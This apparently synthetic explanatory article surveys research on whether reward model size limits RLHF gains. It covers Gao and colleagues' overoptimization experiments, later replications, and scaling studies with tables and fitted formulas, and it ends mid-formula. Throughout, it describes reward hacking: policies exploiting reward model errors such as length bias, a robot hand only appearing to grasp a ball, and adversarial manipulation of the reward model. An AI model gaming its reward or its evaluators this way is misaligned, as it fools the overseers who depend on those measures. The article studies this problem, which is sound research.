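# Reward model size and policy size in RLHF: does the reward model limit the gains?

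## How the reward model could limit what RLHF achieves

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its answers. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. Developers use it as one of several stages in turning a raw language model into a usable assistant. People cannot read every response generated during training, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer. They then train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

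At this stage, the policy learns about people's preferences only through the reward model. Both are usually language models, and developers choose their sizes separately, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network; "7B" means seven billion of them). A small reward model takes less compute to run, but it might make the gains from RLHF stop early. If so, the reward model should be at least as large as the policy.

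### The three steps of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still builds on the same steps.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors write example responses, and the developer trains the language model to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The policy starts as the resulting SFT model.

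The second step produces the reward model. For each of about 33,000 further prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses, and every ranking breaks down into pairs with one chosen and one rejected response. These pairs are the preference data. The reward model is a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. Training lowers this loss on each pair:

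loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Lambert derives the loss from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their strengths. So σ of the gap is the probability that the reward model gives to the human's choice. If the two responses score the same, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Adding five points to every score doesn't change the loss, so a reward of 3.1 has no meaning on its own.

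In the third step the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No human labels enter here. The objective is:

maximize the average of r(prompt, response) − β · KL(policy ‖ SFT model)

The KL term measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the SFT model, where RLHF started. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log( probability under the policy / probability under the SFT model ). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At a KL distance of 1 nat, the policy's responses are typically about 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Developers use this penalty because the reward model was trained on a limited range of responses,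 and its scores are less reliable outside that range.

RLHF algorithms use different information from the reward model. PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses a score for each response. It compares the score with a prediction from another network, the value function, and moves the policy toward responses that score higher than predicted. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the scores of a group of responses to one prompt and converts each into its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations. Online DPO (direct preference optimization on fresh responses) uses only a judgment of which of two new responses is better, as the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes, and shifts probability from the worse response to the better one.

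Online DPO doesn't need a numerical score, so a language model that writes its verdict as text can supply the training signal directly. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used such judges instead of a scoring model.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

The reward model's score, called the proxy reward, stands in for the true quality that developers want. Experiments also need a stand-in for true quality itself, because paying people to rate every stage of every run is too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses one large reward model in place of human raters. Its scores are defined as the truth and called the gold reward, and smaller reward models are trained on its labels.

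Experimenters usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size gap imitates real RLHF, where human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. The imitation is imperfect because two reward models of the same kind may share blind spots that people don't have. Gao and colleagues name this correlation as one reason their setup might not carry over to the real world.

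The proxy and gold rewards typically rise together for a while, and then the gold reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Training past the point where the gold reward starts to fall is called overoptimization, and the highest gold reward before the fall is the peak. In other runs, the gold reward stops rising but doesn't fall, which is called a plateau.

A reward model can also be used without training the policy. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL distance from the starting model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 nats for 4 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL distance can compare two runs of one method but not runs of different methods.

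### Why a small reward model might be the limit

Suppose the policy can write two proofs, one sound and one with a subtle gap, and a small reward model gives both nearly the same score. PPO or GRPO will then reinforce the sound proof barely more than the flawed one, however many prompts the developer adds. The policy could have learned the difference if the reward model had scored the sound proof clearly higher.

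Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model can train a policy slowly even if it ranks every pair of responses correctly. This happens when its reward variance is low. Reward variance measures how widely the model spreads its scores over the responses the policy is likely to produce. The time the expected reward needs to rise by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the lower bound on training time tenfold. In one experiment, they squeezed together the scores of a perfectly accurate reward model without changing their order. The resulting model improved a 2.8B policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only about 60 to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly.

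The theorem does not tie variance to parameter count, though, so a small reward model can produce widely spread but inaccurate scores. Among four public reward models that Razin and colleagues compared, a 2B one had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward. It was also inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise correspondingly.

A small reward model could also limit the gains through its errors, because training pushes the policy toward high-scoring responses, including those scored highly by mistake. Gao and colleagues distinguish several kinds of mistake, two of which have quite different effects. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold reward. With equal variances, half the apparent gain is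 real. This kind of noise slows progress but can never make the gold reward fall.

For response quality to fall during RLHF, the reward model's errors have to get worse as the policy changes. Response length is one example. If longer answers were always better in the preference data, the reward model may score length itself, which works until the policy's answers are longer than any in the data. After that, extra length keeps raising the proxy reward but adds nothing to quality. *D2PO* (2024) describes the same problem, in which the preference data come from a fixed set of responses while the policy's outputs keep shifting, so the reward model's signal may degrade. A larger reward model might do better here because it starts with a richer representation of text and depends less on a crude proxy like length, which is plausible but a guess until someone measures it.

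### Rival explanations

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that as they trained on more prompts, results on most reasoning tests improved quickly and then flattened, while the reward kept rising. A reward model that is too small is one proposed explanation for this pattern. They suggest inaccurate reward models or weak policy optimization as causes, but a reward model can be inaccurate for reasons unrelated to its size.

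The reward model may have been trained on too little preference data, or on data from the wrong responses. *DeepSeekMath* proposes dealing with outdated data by continuing to train the reward model on samples from the current policy, mixed with 10% of the older data. This does not change the reward model's size.

Alternatively, the labels may be noisy. In Ouyang and colleagues' work on InstructGPT, labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. The limit this puts on a reward model's accuracy depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs, which the agreement rate alone doesn't show. If it all comes from pairs where labelers are equally likely to choose either response, no reward model can match a labeler's choice more than about 73% of the time. If labelers are equally likely to make a mistake on every pair, the limit is about 84%. The 6B reward models matched 72.4% of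 the choices of the labelers they were trained on. In the first case, they were already at the limit, and a reward model of any size would have done no better on this measure. In the second, they were more than ten points below it.

A strong policy may also have little room left to improve on the chosen measure, in which case its gains will be small under any reward model.

The last possible cause of limited gains is the optimizer, which best-of-N sampling can help check. If picking the best of 16 responses with a reward model improves results a lot, but training the policy against the same reward model improves them only a little, then the reward model could already identify better responses than the policy learned to produce. In that case, the training method accounts for some of the shortfall, and a larger reward model would not be the obvious fix.

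### Three claims about size

"The reward model is too small" can mean at least three things, and people often run them together:

1. A larger reward model raises the best quality that the policy reaches.
2. A larger reward model lets training run longer before quality plateaus or falls.
3. What counts is the reward model's size relative to the policy, rather than its size alone.

The first two concern the height of the curve's peak and when in training the peak occurs, and either can change without the other. A larger reward model might bring the policy to a higher peak in the same number of steps. It might also delay the decline by thousands of steps without raising the peak, which would gain nothing for a developer who stops at the peak anyway.

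Advice such as "make the reward model at least as big as the policy" assumes that relative size matters because a smaller model can't tell which of a larger policy's responses are better. But judging an answer often takes less skill than producing it, so a reward model much smaller than the policy might be good enough. Razin and colleagues prove that different starting policies can need different reward models, but their proof doesn't depend on size. In it, each reward model favors a response that one group of policies almost never produces. So which policy a reward model is paired with can matter even if their relative size does not.

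### A grid of sizes

A grid with reward model size on one axis and policy size on the other shows which experiments can test which claim. Each cell below gives the reward model's size divided by the policy's, using illustrative sizes.

| | 1B reward model | 4B reward model | 16B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B policy | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 4B policy | 1/4 | 1 | 4 |
| 16B policy | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1 |

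An experiment that fixes the policy and varies the size of the reward model can test whether a larger reward model raises the best quality the policy reaches, and whether it delays the plateau or fall in quality. It can't separate the effect of the reward model's absolute size from the effect of its size relative to the policy, because the two change together when the policy is fixed. If a 4B policy does better with a 16B reward model than with a 4B one, the cause could be that the reward model has 16B parameters or that it is four times the size of the policy.

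Down each column, the policy gets larger while the reward model stays the same. The reward model therefore becomes smaller relative to the policy, but the policy also has less room to improve. Either change could explain why larger policies tend to gain less from a fixed reward model.

If the policy and reward model are kept the same size and results improve as both grow, the improvement could come from the larger policy, the larger reward model or the combination of the two. Results from equal-sized pairs alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

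Testing the relative-size claim requires comparing several rows. If only absolute size matters, the gains from a larger reward model should level off at about the same column for every policy size. If the ratio matters, they should level off further to the right as the policy grows, near 1B for the 1B policy, near 4B for the 4B policy, and so on. Low headroom would shrink the gains in the lower rows, but there's no clear reason it would change the column where they level off.

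Few experiments vary policy size and reward model size independently. Gao and colleagues mainly used a 1.2B policy, with reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and briefly tried a second policy size. They note that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had scaled the policy and reward model together. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used one 7B policy with reward models from 7B to 72B, so it did not test a reward model smaller than the policy.

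Raychev and colleagues varied both sizes and argue that the two have to be examined together. But their matched comparisons cover only 8 of the 20 possible pairings, with five judge sizes for a 4B policy and four policy sizes for a 4B judge. These comparisons vary judge size only for the 4B policy, so they can't show whether the fading point changes with policy size.

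## OpenAI's 2022 experiment with a simulated human judge

In October 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment that varied reward model size by a factor of 1,000 while holding the policy fixed. A year later, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* still described it as the only systematic study of overoptimization. Many later experiments use the same design.

Earlier researchers had seen quality fall with too much training, but nobody had measured it carefully. The differences between neighboring points on the curve are small, so each point would need many human comparisons. A simulated judge made it practical to repeat the measurement for every reward model size.

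### How the simulation worked

The gold model was InstructGPT's 6B reward model. The policy was a 1.2B GPT-3 model after supervised fine-tuning. It generated two responses to each prompt, the gold model scored both, and Gao and colleagues labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way. They trained the proxy reward models on 90,000 of them and used the other 10,000 to measure validation loss, the reward model's loss on pairs it hasn't trained on.

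These labels are cleaner than human ones. The response with the higher gold score always wins, even if the margin is tiny, whereas InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed with each other. (The team also tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold scores, and got noisier results.)

The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, or from 1/400 to 2.5 times the policy's size. Two even smaller reward models did little better than guessing, so the team left them out. The team used each proxy to guide the policy through both best-of-N sampling and PPO. They shifted all scores so that the SFT model's average is zero, and scaled the gold scores so that one unit is one standard deviation.

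One riddle from the experiment illustrates what goes wrong. The prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the reward model had 12M parameters. Out of 10 responses, it picked "A sponge". Out of 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Out of 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole. The gold model scored that at 0.55, above the correct answer, so the simulated judge also makes mistakes. Scores on single prompts vary erratically, and the smooth curves only appear in averages over many prompts.

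### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL distance. They took the square root because KL behaves like a squared distance. Two simple formulas fit the results:

best-of-N: gold reward = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are fitted to the measured curves, and this β is not the KL penalty coefficient in the RLHF objective. In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gold reward at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero. β determines how quickly the curve flattens and then falls.

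The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only afterwards ran the experiment out to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. The new data matched the formula's prediction. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. The team settled on it after trying several alternatives, and it can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

The formula has some outside support. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted it to DPO and two related methods, which train the policy directly on a fixed set of preference data, with no separate reward model. They measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts. The formula fit well, but so did a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-N shape. The evidence that quality rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence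 for the curve's exact shape.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use one value of α for every reward model, while β fell by about the same amount with each doubling of reward model size. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly with size. The team reports no break in the trend around 1.2B parameters, where the reward model is as large as the policy. One would expect a break there if a reward model had to be as large as its policy to be useful.

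### What "a larger reward model delays the peak" means

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope is zero:

α − β · log d − β = 0, which gives d* = exp(α/β − 1)

At that point the bracket in the formula shrinks to β, so the gold reward at the peak is β · d*. (For best-of-N, the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β.)

Take some invented coefficients, with α fixed at 1. A lower β stands for a larger reward model.

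| β | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.79 |
| 0.3 | 10.31 | 106 | 3.09 |

Cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 lets the policy move almost three times as far in KL before further training lowers its quality, and raises its peak quality by about a third. With α fixed, a larger reward model therefore always both delays the peak and raises it, and the delay is the larger effect.

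The delay looks smaller when measured in training steps. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. In the example, the peak would then come about 65% later. This assumes that the policy moves equally fast under both reward models, which it may not. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, policies moved more slowly under the largest reward model, and the team extended those runs from 3,000 steps to 6,000.

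How much a developer gains from the larger reward model depends on when training stops. At a KL of 4 nats, the gold reward in the example is 1.31 with β at 0.5 and 1.45 with β at 0.4, a difference of 0.14. The difference between the two peaks is 0.43. A developer who trains briefly could reasonably decide that the larger reward model isn't worth its cost.

The last row of the table shows the risk of extrapolating. If β kept dropping by the same amount with every doubling, the peak would rise faster and faster, and once β reached zero there would be no peak at all, which seems very unlikely. The largest proxy was also only half the size of the gold model, so these fits can't show what happens when a reward model is as capable as the judge it imitates.

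### Why the gold reward falls

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to two forms of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Both forms come from Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of independent noise in the proxy reward. Extremal Goodhart occurs when a pattern in the training data, such as longer answers being better, fails outside the range of that data. The proxy rewards in the experiment grew roughly linearly with d. The team attributes the gap between that slope and α to regressional Goodhart. It attributes most of β to extremal Goodhart, reasoning that well-behaved noise can't make the gold reward fall, as it did.

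On this reading, a larger reward model helps mainly by making fewer mistakes on responses unlike those it was trained on. Rafailov and colleagues found supporting evidence in DPO, where the policy doubles as its own reward model because the change in a response's log-probability during training acts as its reward. Response length alone explained far more of this implicit reward in a 1B model than in models of 2.8B and 6.9B. This is decent evidence that smaller models rely more on crude features, although it comes from a method without a separate reward model.

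The coefficients match the causes only loosely. When a reader on the forum LessWrong doubted that the effects could be separated so neatly, Gao and colleagues replied that one part of the regressional effect can be separated cleanly and that the rest is "a bit blurry". Goodhart's law also has a causal version. For example, if length and quality are correlated only because informative answers tend to be both long and good, selecting for length makes answers longer but not better. In these curves, that effect would look the same as noise.

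### A larger policy against the same reward model

If the ratio of policy size to reward model size matters, a larger policy should overoptimize the same small reward model sooner. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained both the 1.2B policy and a 6B policy against a 12M reward model.

The 6B policy started at a higher gold reward and, as expected with less room to improve, gained less from optimization than the smaller policy. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which shows how much the policy exploits the reward model's errors, was also almost the same. The 6B policy's KL distance grew more slowly per training step, so it didn't reach the peak sooner.

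They repeated the comparison with a 3B reward model and got similar results. This second pair of runs is more relevant to the question of relative size, because the reward model is two and a half times as large as the 1.2B policy but half as large as the 6B policy. Overoptimization apparently set in at the same point whether the reward model was larger or smaller than its policy.

The team found this surprising and offered a tentative explanation, building on an argument by Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022). RLHF with a KL penalty can be seen as Bayesian inference, with the SFT model as the prior (the beliefs held before seeing the evidence) and the reward as the evidence. Ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The reward model alone determines that factor. A larger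 policy would provide a better prior, because it imitates the human demonstrations more accurately, but it wouldn't optimize against the reward model any more strongly. The experiment didn't test this hypothesis.

The evidence comes from only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues called it "very preliminary" in their forum post. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) still cite it in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* as one reason for running all their experiments on a single 410M policy.

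Some newer evidence conflicts with OpenAI's result. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of four sizes against 4B judges. With a judge that reasons in writing before its verdict, the 8B policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4B policy at around step 320, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end of the run. With a judge that gives only its verdict, the 4B and 8B policies both peaked late. These results are hard to compare directly with OpenAI's because Raychev and colleagues used online DPO instead of PPO and located the peaks in steps instead of KL. Both results could be right if their 8B policy moved further in KL per step, but in OpenAI's runs the larger policy moved less per step.

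### How much preference data the reward models needed

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward models. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and a reward model trained on 2,000 comparisons reached 0.686. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Four passes over the 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

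Above the threshold, every reward model improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger ones didn't need much less data to reach the threshold, though. The team notes that this last result contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of the setup.

The OpenAI researchers found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since proposed that the attainable gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

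Gao and colleagues also used the data sweep to test their guess that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, even if one reached that loss with more parameters and the other with more data. If so, a developer could get the same robustness by collecting more labels instead of using a larger reward model. They compared gold rewards at best-of-1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for the idea.

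*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* later trained five 44M reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed. The one with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimize under best-of-N sampling, while others with lower losses did. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because most of the points in OpenAI's comparison are averages over several seeds. Loss may predict how reward models of a given kind do on average but still be a poor guide to how a particular one will do.

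### Refreshing the reward model

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of training a new reward model partway through, on fresh preference data from the current policy.

Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each round. Each round covers d/k and contributes (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives:

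gold reward = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

The benefit of refreshing is therefore β · d · log k. It grows with β, so the formula implies that weak reward models gain the most. With the same invented coefficients and d = 4, the smaller reward model (β = 0.5) gives a gold reward of 1.23 if used throughout and 2.61 if refreshed once. For the larger one (β = 0.4), the figures are 1.78 and 2.89. The smaller reward model with one refresh does better than the larger one without, and refreshing both roughly halves the difference between them.

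This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. The formula also must fail when the rounds are very short. Once d/k drops below 1, the logarithm turns negative and a higher β raises the predicted gold reward, so the formula would favor the worse reward model. It also implies that if every round ran to its own peak, k rounds would give k times the improvement of one, without limit.

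Wolf and colleagues tried four rounds with a 7B gold model, a 410M policy and reward models of 70M and 160M. Refreshing helped. In the first round, the gold reward dropped below its starting level once the KL distance passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high KL. However, the gains flattened after about three rounds instead of growing steadily as in the formula, and some overoptimization remained.

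The formula also assumes that each round starts from the previous round's policy, which worked badly. Policies that overoptimized in an early round didn't recover, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The most reliable method was to restart from the SFT model each round and train the reward model on pooled data from all rounds. Part of this method's advantage comes from having more data, since the pool grows each round. But versions that kept the amount of data constant also clearly beat the first round, so newer data helps even without an increase in quantity.

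The 160M reward models did better than the 70M ones throughout. Refreshing only partly made up for a reward model's small size.

### Replications, and what a simulated judge leaves out

The basic curve has held up in other settings. Gao and colleagues saw similar curves when a model answered questions by browsing the web. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* switched to openly available models, with a 1.4B policy, reward models of 7M, 44M and 1.3B, and a 7B gold model, and found the same trends with reward model size and data. The best-of-N runs could only go up to 12,500 samples, so 25% of the labels had to be flipped to make the overoptimization visible.

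*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used a policy and a reward model with 1.3B parameters each, and a 6.7B gold model. Under ordinary PPO, the gold reward again rose and then fell, so matching the two sizes is not enough to prevent overoptimization.

However, all of these replications use a simulated judge, so they share the original's main weakness. Real training has a second gap, between the labels people give and what they want, and none of the curves here include it. A labeler may prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A larger reward model would presumably not help, because it would learn to predict that kind of mistaken approval more accurately.

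Most of the runs also had no KL penalty, though developers normally use one. The team tested several penalty strengths with a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B reward model. The penalty made training settle at a shorter KL distance but didn't change the gold reward at any given distance, so it had a similar effect to stopping early. If that holds generally, the results on reward model size would also apply to runs with a penalty. The team cautions that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings, which were mostly the PPO defaults.

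Finally, the policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose. Gao and colleagues call such manipulation adversarial Goodhart and warn that their formulas may break down when it appears. The finding about policy size looks especially vulnerable to this. A 6B model drifted into the reward model's errors at about the same KL distance as a 1.2B one, but a policy that could find those errors and aim for them might exploit them at a much smaller distance, and policy size could then matter a great deal.

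## A 2024 test with policies from 9B to 200B parameters

In December 2024, Hou and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI tested the effect of reward model size, using much larger models than OpenAI's and no simulated judge. They trained more than 20 models from Zhipu's GLM family, with 9B, 32B and 200B parameters, and measured quality mainly on tests with known answers. An answer key doesn't share a reward model's blind spots, so these results avoid the main weakness of OpenAI's experiment.

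The runs cover only some combinations of policy and reward model size. One set of runs trained a 9B policy against 9B and 32B reward models. Another trained policies from 9B to 200B against 32B and 200B reward models.

### What the reward models learned

For chat, each reward model learned from preference data with the usual pairwise loss. For mathematics and programming, it learned to predict whether a response was correct. About 40% of the data was chat, 30% mathematics and 30% code. The reasoning results therefore rely on correctness labels, which should be more reliable than people's opinions of a chat response.

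During policy training, the team sampled several responses to each prompt and standardized their scores within the group, as GRPO does, even when using PPO. Scaling down all of a reward model's scores wouldn't change the standardized scores, so the low reward variance that Razin and colleagues studied probably isn't what limits the gains from the smaller reward model. If the larger one does better, it's more likely because it makes fewer mistakes.

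### Two reward models for one 9B policy

The table gives the 9B policy's scores, in percent, before and after PPO. The benchmarks are MATH (competition math problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming tasks), GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects).

| Reward model | Samples per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
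|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9B | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 9B | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

With 4 samples per prompt, the 32B reward model beats the 9B one by 1.2 points on average. With 16 samples, its advantage halves to 0.6. Going from 4 samples to 16 adds 0.7 points under the 9B reward model but only 0.1 under the 32B one. So the larger reward model helps more than quadrupling the number of samples does. Making both changes adds 1.3 points, less than the 1.9 they would add if their effects were independent.

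One possible reason for the overlap is that some of the smaller reward model's errors vary randomly from response to response. Sampling more responses would average these errors out and leave the larger reward model less to correct. Hou and colleagues found that the reward rose faster with more samples, and suggest either more accurate reward estimates or simply larger batches as the cause. (The number of updates stayed the same, so each update used more responses.)

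The halving also depends on MMLU, where the policy did worse under the larger reward model. On the other four tests, the 32B model's lead shrinks less, from 1.6 points to 1.1. Most of that decline comes from MATH, where the lead drops from 2.1 points to 0.5, while the lead on GSM8K doesn't shrink.

These differences are small, and the team gives no error bars for them. With the same 9B reward model and 4 samples, PPO scored 3 points higher than GRPO on LiveCodeBench, so a gap of half a point on any one test means little. The direction of the differences is more convincing, because the 32B reward model led to higher scores than the 9B one in all 16 comparisons, which cover four reasoning tests, two algorithms and two sample counts. These comparisons aren't independent, though, since they all use the same two reward models. A second 9B reward model, trained with a different random seed, might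 have done somewhat better or worse.

### Chat and general knowledge

The larger reward model helped on some tasks, but the 9B one had a clear advantage on general chat. The team tested this with AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark, after removing its mathematics and reasoning questions. Quality on the remaining questions also dropped markedly when the team sampled 16 responses per prompt.

Hou and colleagues guess that a larger reward model tends to fit the noise in human preference labels. This is plausible, because a model with more parameters can more easily memorize a labeler's arbitrary choices, and correctness labels contain fewer arbitrary choices. It would also explain why the same reward model could help with mathematics and hurt with chat. But they don't report how accurately the two reward models predicted new human preferences, the obvious way to check this.

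*WorldPM* (2025) offers some indirect evidence from preference models of 1.5B to 72B parameters, trained on 15 million examples from public forums. The larger models were better at judging questions with definite answers and at detecting deceptive features in responses. On the subjective preferences of small groups of people or AI models, size made no consistent difference. This fits the idea that larger reward models help little with matters of taste. But the guess about noise requires that they do harm, which these results don't show. The results also concern the preference models' own judgments, not policies trained against them.

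Hou and colleagues describe the fall in MMLU score under the 32B reward model as an alignment tax, meaning that the policy lost some of its general ability while training for something else. With PPO, the score fell from 71.4 to 70.4 with 4 samples and to 69.4 with 16. With GRPO and the same reward model, it was 72.0 with 4 samples and 71.4 with 16, no lower than before training, so the larger reward model can't be the whole cause of the fall.

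### Larger policies gained less

The team then held the reward model fixed and varied the policy. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench fell from 4.4% for the 9B policy to 1.9% for the 200B policy. These figures must be percentage points, because the table above shows a gain of about 4.5 points on the same three tests with 4 samples. OpenAI's two smaller policies showed the same pattern.

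Hou and colleagues call this shrinking gain inverse scaling. The larger policy still starts from a higher score, so it may well finish ahead. In the experiments by Raychev and colleagues, for example, the largest policy reached the highest peak.

The gains shrank as the policy grew under both the 32B and the 200B reward model, so a reward model that is too small for the policy doesn't seem to be the cause. The 32B reward model has more than three times as many parameters as the 9B policy but only about a sixth as many as the 200B one. The 200B reward model is never smaller than the policy, so it should have prevented the decline if relative size were the problem.

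This suggests that headroom, the room a policy has left to improve, is at least part of the cause. The 200B reward model could still have made the decline less steep, and its size relative to the policy also fell, from about 22 times as large to equal. Reward model size could therefore still be a cause if a reward model needs to be several times larger than its policy. But the results count against the more common advice that matching the policy's size is enough.

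A rough calculation suggests that having fewer errors left to fix doesn't fully explain the 200B policy's smaller gain. The 9B SFT model averaged 32.3% on the three tests, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. If training removed the same share of the 200B policy's errors, its gain of 1.9 points would mean it started at about 71%, which is implausibly high for 2024. *T1* (Hou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4o at 76.6% on 500 of the MATH problems and 53.6% on GPQA, so even GPT-4o would have needed about 83% on LiveCodeBench to average 71%.

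So training probably removed a smaller share of the larger policy's errors. Its remaining errors may have been harder to fix because the easy ones were already gone. The reward models may also have been worse at detecting a stronger policy's mistakes. Or the 200B policy may have changed less during training. The team used the same training strategy for all sizes, and in OpenAI's runs the larger policy moved less per step.

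### Policies trained without a reward model

Replacing the reward model with an automatic check of the final answer is one way to separate these explanations. If limited headroom causes the shrinking gains, they should also shrink with a correct reward. If they don't, the reward model or the training method is the more likely cause.

A policy's room for improvement matters in some cases. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) compares policies of the same size but different strength, using PPO with rewards for correct answers and for intermediate steps. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which was already very strong for its size, gained only 2.20 points on GSM8K and 0.78 on MATH. Among the 1.5B models, the older Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct improved the most, so policy size can't explain the difference.

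*T1*, which has the same first author as the 2024 paper, reports results that suggest the opposite. Its policies received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The table shows each policy's gain over its own SFT model in percentage points. AIME, a mathematics competition, and Omni-MATH, a problem set, are harder benchmarks.

| Policy | MATH (500 problems) | AIME 2024 | Omni-MATH (500 problems) | GPQA |
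|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 5.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.2 | 20.2 | 10.1 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.0 | 25.7 | 15.0 | 6.6 |

Both larger policies gained more than the 9B one on every test, although they started with higher scores. The 9B policy comes from a different model family, and the 32B policy could write longer responses than the other two, so the differences in gains may not be due to size alone. Still, gains evidently don't have to shrink as policies grow.

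The gains can't be credited to the correct reward alone, because *T1* also changed much of the training method. The team sampled 64 responses per prompt, trained the SFT models on examples of trial and error, and kept only problems that a model solved in fewer than 30% of attempts. They also made sampling more random. The 14B policy reached 29.3% on AIME with a sampling temperature (the setting for randomness) of 1.2, and 19.1% with 0.9. A difference that large could easily hide or reverse an effect of policy size.

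Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, kept the method fixed and varied size more carefully. They used GRPO with the same kind of right-or-wrong reward to train Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B on mathematics. Their results fit this formula:

log L = −k(N) · log X + E(N), where k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

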